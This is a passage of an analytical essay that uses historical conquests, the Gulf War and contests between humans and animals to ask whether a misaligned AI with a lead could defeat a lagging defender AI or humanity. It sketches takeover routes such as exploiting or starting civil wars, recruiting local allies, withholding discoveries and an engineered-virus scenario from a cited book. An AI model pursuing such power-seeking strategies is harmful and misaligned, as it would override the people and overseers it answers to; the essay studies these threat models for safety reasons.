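Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had missed the main cause, which was disease. European diseases killed a huge number of native people, by some estimates 60 to 90 percent of the Incas, while the invaders had considerable immunity. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had long lived with the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

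Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards' opponents would have outnumbered them by orders of magnitude even after losing 90 percent of their people. The lesson would then be that, in a time of chaos, a small force can take over a region 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. This assumes that a society that loses 90 percent of its people loses about 90 percent of its power. Barnett thought such a society would lose nearly all its power, because the survivors could no longer coordinate.

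The timing of the epidemics supports Kokotajlo better in Mexico than in Peru. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured Moctezuma and won over Tlaxcala, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru the epidemic came before the conquest and brought on the war of succession that Pizarro exploited.

Kokotajlo at first accepted part of the objection and said his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least." He withdrew that caveat after reading three long histories, one of them a nineteenth-century narrative written before scholars had much of the documentary evidence now available. His stronger argument is that disarray is common. Civil wars happen without epidemics, and an AI could wait for a civil war or help start one.

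Immunity also cannot explain why Europeans were the ones pursuing conquest. The economic historian Philip Hoffman notes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that invaders from China, Japan, South Asia or the Middle East would have survived the same diseases.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the story of a tiny force beating an empire. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, first published in 2003, Restall (2023) argues that a few Spaniards did not bring down great empires with stunning speed. Their black and native allies vastly outnumbered them, and native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. If he is right, comparing 500 Spaniards with several million Aztecs is misleading. The armies that fought over Tenochtitlan may have been about the same size.

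The help of Tlaxcalan allies makes Cortés's victory less miraculous but not reassuring. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join him and probably did not expect him to end up ruling them. A misaligned AI could likewise gain power by helping people defeat rivals they already hated, and those people would supply most of the resources.

SuperSummary's study guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* lists the five factors that Restall thinks explain the outcome: disease, disunity among native peoples, the steel sword, different customs of war, and a wider age of expansion that included the Aztec and Inca empires. Under customs of war, Restall notes that native people were fighting on their own land with homes and families to protect, while the Spaniards had only their lives to lose, which he thinks made the Spaniards more adaptable. In the wars Mack studied, such high stakes helped the invaded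 side hold out, but in Mexico and Peru they may have made people more willing to compromise, particularly when the invaders had nowhere to withdraw to.

Restall also points out that Cortés was following ordinary Spanish practice, not showing genius, when he seized a native ruler. This undermines the legend of Cortés but fits Kokotajlo's claim that the Spaniards had done this sort of thing before.

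### The kind of gap the Spaniards had

Historians disagree about how much weapons mattered. Restall plays down guns and horses in favour of the sword, and *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education, criticises his case against the superiority of Spanish weaponry as weak. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), puts technology at the centre of her explanation. She includes steel, horses, ships, navigation and printing presses, and counts disease as an indirect result of some of them. Much of this technology was old. If a Roman legion had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would also have had steel or iron, horses and disciplined formations. The gap in weapons may therefore have been wider than Kokotajlo supposed.

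Drawing on the biologist Jared Diamond, Townsend attributes the difference in technology to the wild plants available in each region, and she is firm that a difference in intelligence did not cause it. People in the Fertile Crescent could domesticate protein-rich wheat and peas, while people in Mexico needed thousands of years to breed useful maize from a grass with tiny seeds. Full-time farming therefore began later in Mexico, as did the technology that tends to follow it. Townsend also rejects the story that the Mexica took Cortés for a returning god, which she traces to accounts written decades after the conquest. In her view, the Mexica noticed the difference in technology at once and responded to it intelligently.

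Besides their weapons, the Spaniards had an advantage in knowledge. Pizarro knew the story of the Aztecs' defeat well and had talked to Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had not heard about it. A reliable report from Mexico might have kept Atahualpa from walking into the ambush, and he was already intelligent enough to understand one. Manco Inca's destruction of four Spanish columns suggests that the Incas learned quickly, but by then the Spaniards held the capital and had local allies.

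By contrast, when an American fleet arrived in 1853 to force Japan open, the Japanese government already knew it was coming because the Dutch had told them. The shogun, who held the real power, stayed well away from the visitors. Kokotajlo suggested in a discussion of his post that this advance knowledge helped Japan keep its independence, although he thought national unity or American restraint might have mattered more.

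This is somewhat encouraging for a defender AI that lags mainly in knowledge. It can read every history of conquest, and others can warn it about tricks that have worked elsewhere. But it may still learn too late, as the Incas did, if the first use of a trick decides the contest.

Kokotajlo's argument also depends on intelligence being able to substitute for experience. He grants that no AI would have practised taking over the world, but writes that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits." That may be true, but the conquests cannot support it, because neither side was more intelligent. He adds that if the Spaniards had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion is even stronger, since they won without one. But then their weapons and immunity would explain more of their success, and they brought those with them, while a new AI would have to get its weapons from somebody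 or build them.

### The Gulf War as a measure of a lead

The Gulf War is a simpler test of how much a lead matters than the Spanish conquests, because no epidemic or native uprising helped the coalition rout Iraq's army in 1991. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the war as such a test in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series on the race to build superintelligence. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

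Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's lopsided victory in the Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. The coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He says these advantages were completely decisive, even though none of them was godlike.

He then argues that superintelligence could speed up research enough to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per calendar year, a country two or three years ahead would have a lead as large as the coalition's over Iraq. He concludes that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly. He also expects the leading country to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, which would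 remove the deterrent that *The Manhattan Trap* treats as a main obstacle to a decisive advantage.

Aschenbrenner is mostly concerned with the United States and China. The same arithmetic could apply to a misaligned AI that was ahead of a defender, but only if the AI could get its designs built, because an extra two years of military research would help little without factories.

### Biddle's explanation

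Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that technology decided the Gulf War, a view Biddle disputed in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). Biddle wanted to explain why the coalition's losses were so low. By his count, 240 of its 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War, another famously one-sided victory. Almost all published forecasts of coalition losses had been too high by a factor of six or more.

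The air campaign alone cannot explain the coalition's low losses, because about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived it. At least 600 of them belonged to units known to have fought back, which is more tanks than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. Superior numbers don't explain them either. The coalition had more troops in the theatre overall, contrary to the impression Aschenbrenner gives, but in several of the main battles the attackers did not outnumber the Iraqis and still lost almost nobody.

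Better tanks alone don't explain the lopsided victory in the Gulf War. The US Marines fought mostly in 1960s-era tanks without the army's advanced sights, guns or armour, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. At the army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in the newest tanks regularly fought mock battles against a practised opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had, and almost always lost.

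Biddle argues that new technology and a large gap in skill multiplied each other's effects. His main example is the battle of 73 Easting, named after a map line. On 26 February 1991 an American cavalry regiment came upon a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, and their fire had destroyed one American vehicle and killed one crew member.

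The Iraqis had made elementary mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The sand marked their positions but gave no protection, because American shells passed straight through it. Their forward observers sent no warning. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their tanks, and when the first shells landed, many mistook them for another air raid and ran to the shelters.

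The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, helped build a detailed computer simulation of the battle. Biddle used it to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had avoided two of these mistakes, or if the Americans had lacked two of their advantages, control of the air and thermal sights, which detect heat and so let gunners see through the sandstorm.

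| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning, as in the real battle | Thermal sights and control of the air | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights and control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights and control of the air | About 2 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and control of the air | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
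| Poor positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |

Against defenders who made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles despite having all their technology. A tank that is properly dug in stays hidden until its own crew can see the enemy, so attackers can't spot it from far away even with long-range sights, and the fight takes place at close range. But the defenders had to avoid both mistakes, because against the full American technology, making one was almost as disastrous as making two. In another run, Biddle kept the technology and the Iraqi mistakes but let the American formation become strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might, and American losses rose from 2 to more than 25.

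Biddle acknowledges that simulation is not reality, and these runs cover only one battle in open desert. The runs with no mistakes also assume more Iraqi skill than is apparent. Biddle (1997), *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, explains that the simulated troops perform at an American standard except for the mistakes he adds. A defence that avoids both mistakes therefore represents an American-quality force with Iraqi equipment, and the Iraqis could not have reached that standard just by digging better positions.

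### Critics of Biddle

The political scientist Daryl Press thought either the coalition's skill or its technology would have been enough for a lopsided victory without the other. He cited a battle at Burqan, where Marines with older weapons beat the Iraqis without loss, and one at Wadi Al Batin, where the Iraqis fought at close range and American armour still protected its crews. Biddle answered that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored at most 11 hits at point-blank range, so the battle hardly tested the technology against a skilled enemy. Even so, those tanks destroyed four of the most advanced American tanks.

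Biddle's replies are convincing about losses, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Biddle himself says that the coalition's victory surprised nobody. For Aschenbrenner's purposes, a victory with ten times as many coalition deaths would still have been decisive. Biddle's evidence shows that a technological lead does not guarantee a victory with few losses against a skilled opponent, but not that the coalition could have lost the war.

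Biddle's account of the Gulf War weakens the comparison between years of technological lead and military results. Iraq was both behind in technology and bad at fighting, so the same lead of 20 to 30 years would achieve less against a well-trained army. Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence would also plan operations and train troops, giving the leading side both of the advantages Biddle describes, better technology and greater skill. In that case, a lead might have a larger effect than it did in the Gulf War.

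### What an error-free defence requires

A defender AI might find it easier than a human army would to avoid failing as the Iraqis did. The Iraqis' worst mistakes were departures from drills that Western armies had known for decades, and every copy of the AI could carry out a known drill correctly, without fear or fatigue. This discipline might help a great deal against an opponent that had better weapons but no new ideas about how to use them.

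But a side that thinks less well will make more mistakes, and Biddle's simulation suggests that each mistake is more damaging when the opponent has better technology. The opponent only needs to find one mistake that its technology can exploit, and a better mind should be good at finding such openings.

A qualitative gap between minds would make the weaker side's position worse in a way that we cannot measure from either case. Biddle could correct the Iraqis' mistakes in his simulation because he knew what they were, and an Iraqi officer could have learned the same things from a manual. Atahualpa would have understood a report about Cortés. A mind on the weaker side of a qualitative gap might follow every rule it knew and still leave a vulnerability that it could not recognise, even after somebody pointed it out.

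If such modest gaps were enough to produce these victories, a qualitative gap would plausibly be enough too, but only if better thinking can supply what the winners had. The Spaniards arrived with ships, steel and a long tradition of conquest, and the coalition arrived with weapons that had taken decades to develop and build. A new AI would first have to acquire its own means of fighting. The winners already had theirs when these wars began, so the wars don't show how long an AI would take to acquire them or whether anyone could stop it in the meantime.

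## Humans and other animals

The Spaniards and the Incas had the same kind of mind, as did the Americans and the Iraqis. Contests between humans and other animals are the only familiar ones in which one side thinks far better than the other. Humans have usually won, often without trying, but some animals have survived determined attempts to get rid of them.

### The gorilla problem

An adult gorilla is far stronger than any person, yet the survival of gorillas depends on what people do with forests, guns and national parks. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the human line, and gorillas now have no say in their own future. In the book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control of their future in a world with machines much more intelligent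 than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar comparison in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, had complained that people who fear runaway AI treat intelligence as a superpower that gives almost supernatural control over the world. Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. He thinks anyone who argues that greater intelligence can't bring much greater power should explain why the same argument doesn't apply to humans and chimpanzees. For example, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket doesn't show that no human could reach the Moon.

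The numbers show how one-sided the relationship has become. These are rough estimates for great apes in the wild:

| Apes | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Western gorillas | 316,000 |
| Chimpanzees | 170,000–300,000 |
| Bornean orangutans | 100,000 |
| Bonobos | At least 15,000–20,000 |
| Sumatran orangutans | 14,000 |
| Eastern gorillas | 8,000 |
| Tapanuli orangutans | Fewer than 800 |

There are about 10,000 people for every wild great ape, and all seven species are endangered or critically endangered. People hunted them for meat and cleared their forests for timber and farmland, but never set out to exterminate them. Mountain gorillas, which belong to the eastern species, have done better lately. About 250 lived in the Virunga mountains in the early 1980s, and the total there and in nearby Bwindi is now a little over 1,000. They recovered because people paid for rangers, vets and tourism,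 not because the gorillas changed their behavior.

The size of the gap in intelligence matters a great deal to the analogy. In an early forum debate about AI, a sceptic objected that intelligence seldom wins power, since people with very high IQs don't rule the world. Another participant replied that differences between people are tiny and that the better comparison is between a human and a dog. An army led by a human would always beat one led by a dog, even if the dog had as long to plan and could use everything other dogs had ever made. The sceptic answered that humans, unlike dogs, can in principle carry out any computation, so an AI could only be faster and less biased. A third participant pointed out that it might be a billion times faster, and might also use much better methods of reasoning than those built into human brains.

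The difference between a dog's mind and a human's is a fair model of a qualitative gap, but the forum exchange doesn't show that two AIs built a few months apart would differ that much. The comparison is more likely to fit ordinary people facing a superintelligence without an AI of their own.

### Brains or culture

Humans may be in charge because of culture rather than cleverer brains, as the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that cultural skills and knowledge build up over generations until they far exceed what anyone could invent alone. Children of two and a half do about as well as chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but are much better at learning from a demonstration. Chimpanzees beat people at some tasks, such as remembering where numerals flashed on a screen.

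People without the right culture can be helpless. Local people lived well in the Australian interior, but the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved there in 1861, partly because they didn't know how to prepare a plant called nardoo safely. Henrich also describes isolated groups that lost the ability to make complex tools when they became too small to sustain their skills.

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor analogy for the gap between AI and humans. Vinding describes two "zero-to-one" differences between humans and chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language, in which they can state and improve theories, and technology that each generation builds on, while chimpanzees have neither. Going from no physics to a physics that predicts the motion of the planets is a large step, and any later improvement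 in those predictions will be small by comparison. Vinding thinks a species can take such steps only once, so an AI could not be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees.

Vinding also notes that the great leap in human power came long after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. It happened between early humans and modern ones, whose brains had roughly the same potential. If culture caused the leap, a machine with a better brain would not automatically repeat it.

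A post on the forum LessWrong, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, adds that the analogy rests on a single case. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards' lives, and leopards quite often kill them. The author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not. The author considers it "a genuinely open question" whether another threshold lies between humans and a future AI.

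These are good reasons to doubt that any lead in intelligence brings control, but they are less convincing as evidence that brains didn't matter. Human power seems to have needed both human brains and human culture. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son. Gua at first learned many household tasks faster than the boy did, but she never learned to speak. She had access to human culture but could not absorb most of it. A child raised without human company, who has a human brain but lacks the culture, also ends up without fluent language.

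A commenter on the LessWrong post quotes the writer David Chapman's claim that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That is probably too strong. Long before anyone farmed or wrote, people had spread to Australia and the Americas, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. Most of the large animals in Australia and the Americas died out within several thousand years of people's arrival, though researchers disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed. A modest amount of culture, in a brain that could use it, had already given humans a large advantage over chimpanzees.

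### AIs that accumulate knowledge

AIs can have culture too. They start with ours, since developers train language models on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they could add to it faster than people do. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimates that it takes 20 to 30 years to train a human expert, while an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky likewise argues that every new human has to start from scratch. A discovery can also take decades to get from one academic field to another, while an AI that was expert in both could use it immediately.

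Yudkowsky offers two pieces of evidence that a single mind can outdo a whole culture. The first is from the board game Go, where human skill is the work of generations of players who learned from one another. In 2017 a program called AlphaGo Zero, which had never seen a human game, taught itself in three days to play far better than any person. The second is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains don't combine very efficiently.

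Neither example settles much. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are simple and a computer can apply them perfectly. Nobody can learn biology or diplomacy entirely by self-play, because those also require doing experiments or dealing with foreign governments. Kasparov won only one game, after a long struggle, and he could read the other side's discussions during it, which gave him an advantage besides being cleverer.

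Vinding could accept nearly all of this, because he grants that knowledge and technology can keep growing. He claims that later growth is merely quantitative, but a quantitative difference can decide a contest. The Incas had language, roads, armies and a large body of accumulated technology, so no zero-to-one difference separated them from the Spaniards, yet Pizarro captured their emperor in an afternoon. If a side's power comes from accumulated knowledge, an AI could become dangerous by accumulating it much faster than people do, without any equivalent of the leap from chimpanzee to human.

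Vinding's chess example has the same problem. Chess players have ratings that predict how they will do against each other. A beginner is rated around 300, the highest rating any human has reached is 2882, and perfect play would rate about 3600 by one estimate. Computers took more than four decades to get from novice level to beating the world champion, with a millionfold increase in computing power. Vinding infers that the range of human ability is wide and that the best humans are surprisingly close to the limit. But by his figures, the best human would be about 700 points behind perfect play and would score only about 1.5 percent against it. A gap that is small compared with the human range is therefore enough to lose nearly every game. Nobody knows whether the best humans are similarly close to the limit in war, persuasion or scientific research.

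Neanderthals would be a better test than chimpanzees, because they had fire, stone tools and brains as large as ours. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread across Europe. Culture evidently did not guarantee their survival. Whether a cleverer species beat them is less clear, because they lived in small, scattered groups, the climate was unstable, and they interbred with the newcomers.

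The culture objection is more encouraging for a defender AI than for people on their own. A defender some months behind the misaligned AI would already have language and accumulated technology. It could read everything people had published and share what each copy learned with all the others, so the chimpanzee is a poor model of it. But the misaligned AI could do the same, so these abilities would give the defender no advantage. The outcome would depend on how fast each AI made discoveries beyond this shared knowledge, and the misaligned AI would have no reason to publish its own.

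### Emus, mosquitoes and rats

Great apes are a discouraging example, but other, less intelligent animals have done much better against people.

The best-known case is the Emu War. In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat farms of Western Australia, and the government sent an army force of Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The emus scattered into small groups when the shooting began. At a dam where about 1,000 of them had gathered, a gun jammed after the soldiers had killed a dozen. The men mounted a gun on a truck, but the truck could not keep up with the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to aim. After about a week the government withdrew the men, then sent them out again.

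Meredith eventually reported 986 kills for 9,860 rounds, exactly ten rounds per bird, and claimed that another 2,500 birds had died of their wounds. Even if both figures are correct, more than four-fifths of the emus survived.

Australia used little of its strength in the Emu War. It sent three men with two machine guns, and people like the story because the birds won. Other methods worked better. The government turned down later requests for soldiers and relied on bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. Farmers also built fences, which kept emus away from the wheat without killing them. Australia still has several hundred thousand emus, mainly because nobody needs to get rid of them. In the nineteenth century, people wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island, where the birds had much less room to scatter.

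Malaria mosquitoes have survived a much more serious effort. In 1955 the World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria, which still kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly by spraying the insides of houses with the insecticide DDT. Many countries got rid of the disease, but the organisation gave up the global goal in 1969. Money and political support had run short, and in many places DDT no longer killed the mosquitoes.

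Through natural selection, mosquitoes acquired a defence against DDT that no individual insect could have invented or understood. In a large population, a few happened to carry mutations that let them survive the insecticide. The rest died in enormous numbers, the survivors bred, and because a new generation takes only a few weeks, resistant mosquitoes soon became common.

The mosquitoes also benefited from people's limited aims. The United States got rid of malaria by the early 1950s but left many of the mosquitoes that can carry it, because they were harmless once the parasite was gone. The contest continues. In 2018 researchers in London wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations using a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a population much faster than ordinary inheritance allows. Nobody has yet released such a gene drive in the wild, partly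 for fear of its other effects.

Rats breed quickly and have evolved resistance to poison. Farmers began using the rat poison warfarin around 1950, and resistant rats turned up in Scotland in 1958. In cities, rats live in sewers and walls and eat rubbish. Residents would have to poison or rebuild much of the city to kill them all, so they settle for keeping the numbers down.

People have got rid of rats where they cared enough to do it. Between 2011 and 2015, helicopters dropped about 300 tonnes of poisoned bait on the South Atlantic island of South Georgia to save its seabirds, and surveyors found no rats there in 2018. Those rats were presumably as intelligent as the rats in London. The Canadian province of Alberta has stayed almost free of rats since the 1950s by patrolling its border.

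### The screwworm

The clearest example of a better mind defeating large numbers is humans' defeat of the New World screwworm, a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow in less than two weeks. Ranchers could treat infested animals one at a time, but there were far too many flies to kill.

Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), saw a way round this. A female screwworm normally mates only once. If people bred huge numbers of males, sterilised them with radiation and released them, most wild females would waste their only mating. Suppose a wild population of a million females and a million males would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. If people release nine million sterile males each generation, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male at first, so the population halves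 instead of growing. As it shrinks, releasing the same number of sterile males produces a higher ratio of sterile to wild males.

| Generation | Wild females | Share that mate with a fertile male |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1 in 19 |
| 3 | About 132,000 | 1 in 69 |
| 4 | About 9,500 | 1 in 950 |
| 5 | About 50 | 1 in 180,000 |

By the sixth generation the expected number of females is well below one. Real populations don't follow the arithmetic exactly, because they are not sealed off and the flies don't mix evenly. But it explains why releasing sterile males succeeds where hunting fails. Each remaining emu is harder to kill than the last, since the survivors are few and far apart. The last female flies are the easiest to stop from breeding, and the sterile males do the work of finding them.

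The campaign had cleared screwworm flies from the United States by 1966, according to *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026), but they came back from Mexico. *Flesh-eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) puts the number of U.S. cases in 1972 at 95,000. The United States and its neighbours then pushed the flies south through Mexico and Central America, and kept releasing sterile males in Panama to keep the others from returning.

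That barrier failed in 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica identified a new outbreak. The flies spread through every country in Central America and into Mexico, and by October 2026 the region had reported more than 209,400 animal cases and 2,850 human cases. Saltman (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm has reached the US*, attributes the flies' return to organised criminals who smuggled cattle north without inspection. On 3 June 2026 the USDA confirmed a case in a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas, as its animal health service announced in *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*.

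For a while Texas seemed to have the flies under control, and *Texas has held off a major screwworm outbreak* (Conroy, 2026) reported fewer than six active cases in August. Numbers then rose sharply in the autumn. By 4 December the country had confirmed 218 animal cases, 163 of them in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and nine in Arizona. Texas had 37 cases in the last week of that count, a weekly record for the outbreak, according to Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026).

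People have known for 70 years how to beat the screwworm fly, but they don't have enough sterile males to do it. In June, politicians of both parties agreed that the country was producing far too few, as Birenbaum (2026) reported in *USDA races to breed sterile flies to combat screwworm in Texas*. A new plant in Texas should eventually release 300 million a week. Charles expects it to open in April 2027, although The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that construction would not finish until November 2027.

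The screwworm's history supports both sides of the argument. Humans defeated the flies by exploiting a weakness in their behaviour. A female can't tell a sterile male from a fertile one and could not have learned to from experience, which illustrates how a qualitative gap in intelligence affects the weaker side. The flies later returned, though they were no cleverer than before, because governments failed to maintain the barriers against them. A weaker mind gets a second chance when its opponent neglects its defences, but a superintelligence may be less likely than a group of governments to do so.

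### Protections that need no cleverness

Emus, mosquitoes, rats and screwworms survived by breeding fast, being numerous, spreading out and not being worth finishing off. Unlike North Vietnam's methods, which took analysis and invention, these protections require no thought. They could therefore keep working for a lagging AI even across a qualitative gap in intelligence, provided the AI could have them.

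Given enough computers, a defender AI could copy itself far faster than a mosquito can breed. But mosquitoes survived DDT because they were not all the same. Copies of one AI are identical, so a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all. To get the kind of protection mosquitoes had, people would need many defender AIs trained in different ways, and would have to accept losing most of them in an attack. Mosquitoes also adapted faster than people could develop new insecticides, each of which took years. A misaligned AI could change its methods at least as quickly as the defenders could change theirs.

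People may well have the material advantage of numbers at first. They could also realistically rely on dispersal, since copies of a defender AI on unconnected machines in many countries would be hard to destroy all at once. But the sterile screwworms show how a clever attacker can overcome both advantages. It can send something that finds the hidden targets by itself, and it can make the defenders' ordinary behaviour work against them.

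The remaining protection is that the opponent may decide an attack isn't worth the losses or effort, or may not care enough to make one. Great powers abandoned small wars for a similar reason, because they had little at stake. The defender can do only a little to bring this about, for instance by making itself harder to attack. Indifference is not always safe either. People were indifferent to gorillas and cut down their forests. Rats did well because they can live on what people throw away, but it isn't obvious that people could live on what a superintelligence left over.

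A defender AI might multiply and scatter as mosquitoes do, but the people it defends can't. Like gorillas, they have one child at a time and take many years to grow up. They also depend on farms, power stations and cities that an attacker can easily find.

Even successful animals have no control over what happens to them. Rats are plentiful only where people haven't yet decided to pay for their removal. The emus of Western Australia remained numerous but lost access to the wheat, because farmers chose where to put the fences. Screwworms are spreading through Texas this winter, and how long they stay depends largely on when people finish building a factory to breed sterile flies.

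## Strategies that the weaker mind cannot see or copy

No screwworm fly could have imagined the plan that drove its species out of the United States. Guerrillas never had a strategy that was beyond their enemies' understanding. Mao published his methods, and an American Marine officer translated them more than twenty years before American troops landed in Vietnam. The generals who lost to guerrillas could imagine guerrilla war, but they failed to adapt to it.

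A side's strategy space is all the courses of action open to it, including those nobody has thought of yet. In a war between people, both sides search roughly the same part of that space. A much better mind might search parts its opponent cannot reach, and the opponent would then have no defence ready. People who worry about superintelligence think this difference is crucial. If they are right, the guerrillas' record is little comfort, because neither side in those wars faced an attack it was unable to imagine.

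### Cognitive uncontainability

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds and so can't make sharp predictions about what it can do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. To a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

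A better mind can surprise people only where there is enough left to discover. Yudkowsky calls such a setting a rich domain. *Rich domain* defines it as one where the possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best ones, and where what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily rule events out. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, so even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

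The real world is much richer than any board game. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an article on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas, lists ways to win an actual game of chess, such as bribing the opponent with candy, switching the pieces while nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. The article's precise claim is more modest than its title, giving at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence would be uncontainable, unless people had restricted its options very severely.

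An agent is strongly uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to form plans we wouldn't recognise as good. In *Strong uncontainability*, Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century trying to cool a house. They would understand a scheme to run river water over the walls. But even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to work until somebody told them how pressure affects temperature and how electricity drives a motor.

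This example involves a gap in knowledge, since people in the eleventh century had the same brains as we do and could have learned the physics. One side can therefore baffle the other without a qualitative gap between their minds. A defender AI that lags only in knowledge could be baffled too, because its opponent would not supply the missing explanation.

Yudkowsky also notes that an AI could be less competent overall than people and still surprise them, if it searched a part of the strategy space that they find hard to handle. By the same reasoning, a defender AI built very differently from a more capable opponent might sometimes surprise it, though surprising an opponent is much easier than beating it.

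### Predicting the winner but not the moves

It may be reasonable to be confident that a superintelligence would win even if nobody can foresee what it would do. Chess players often predict who will win a game without being able to predict the moves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give an example in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone can predict that the former world champion Magnus Carlsen would beat an ordinary player. The ordinary player can't predict Carlsen's moves, because somebody who could always do so could play those moves and would be as good as Carlsen. The result is predictable because many different games would end with Carlsen winning.

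In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the moves are hard to predict but the result is easy to predict. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their comparison with an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can say where each molecule will be in ten minutes, but the ice will certainly melt.

These forecasts, however, rest on evidence. Carlsen has played thousands of recorded games, and physicists can show that nearly all the possible arrangements of the molecules are liquid. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, or a count of the ways such a contest could go. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but objects that the comparison with physics suggests too much certainty.

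The size of the gap matters here too. Yudkowsky and Soares call one player "efficient" relative to another if the other can't predict any of the first player's mistakes. They imagine advanced aliens estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate would be wrong, but we couldn't tell whether it was too high or too low. Likewise, a weak player who thinks Carlsen has made a bad move should doubt their own analysis.

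A player facing an opponent who is only moderately better will usually lose, but will sometimes correctly spot a blunder. Similarly, a defender AI only slightly less capable than its opponent might catch and exploit some of the opponent's mistakes, while people without such an AI might catch none.

### The Aztecs and the guns

The book's chapter on a conflict with a superintelligence is called "We'd Lose". Yudkowsky and Soares expect an attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible", which they compare to the guns the Aztecs faced. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes their version of the story, in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish invaders, unaware that guns exist.

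*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't predict which technology an AI would use. In one of its scenarios, the AI releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people then turn to the AI for cures. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* explains that this is just one example of the many ways the smartest entity around could do something nobody had dreamed of.

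The real Aztecs are an awkward example of defeat by an unknown weapon. Unfamiliar guns gave the invaders an early advantage, but by the final siege the Aztecs had known about guns for about two years.

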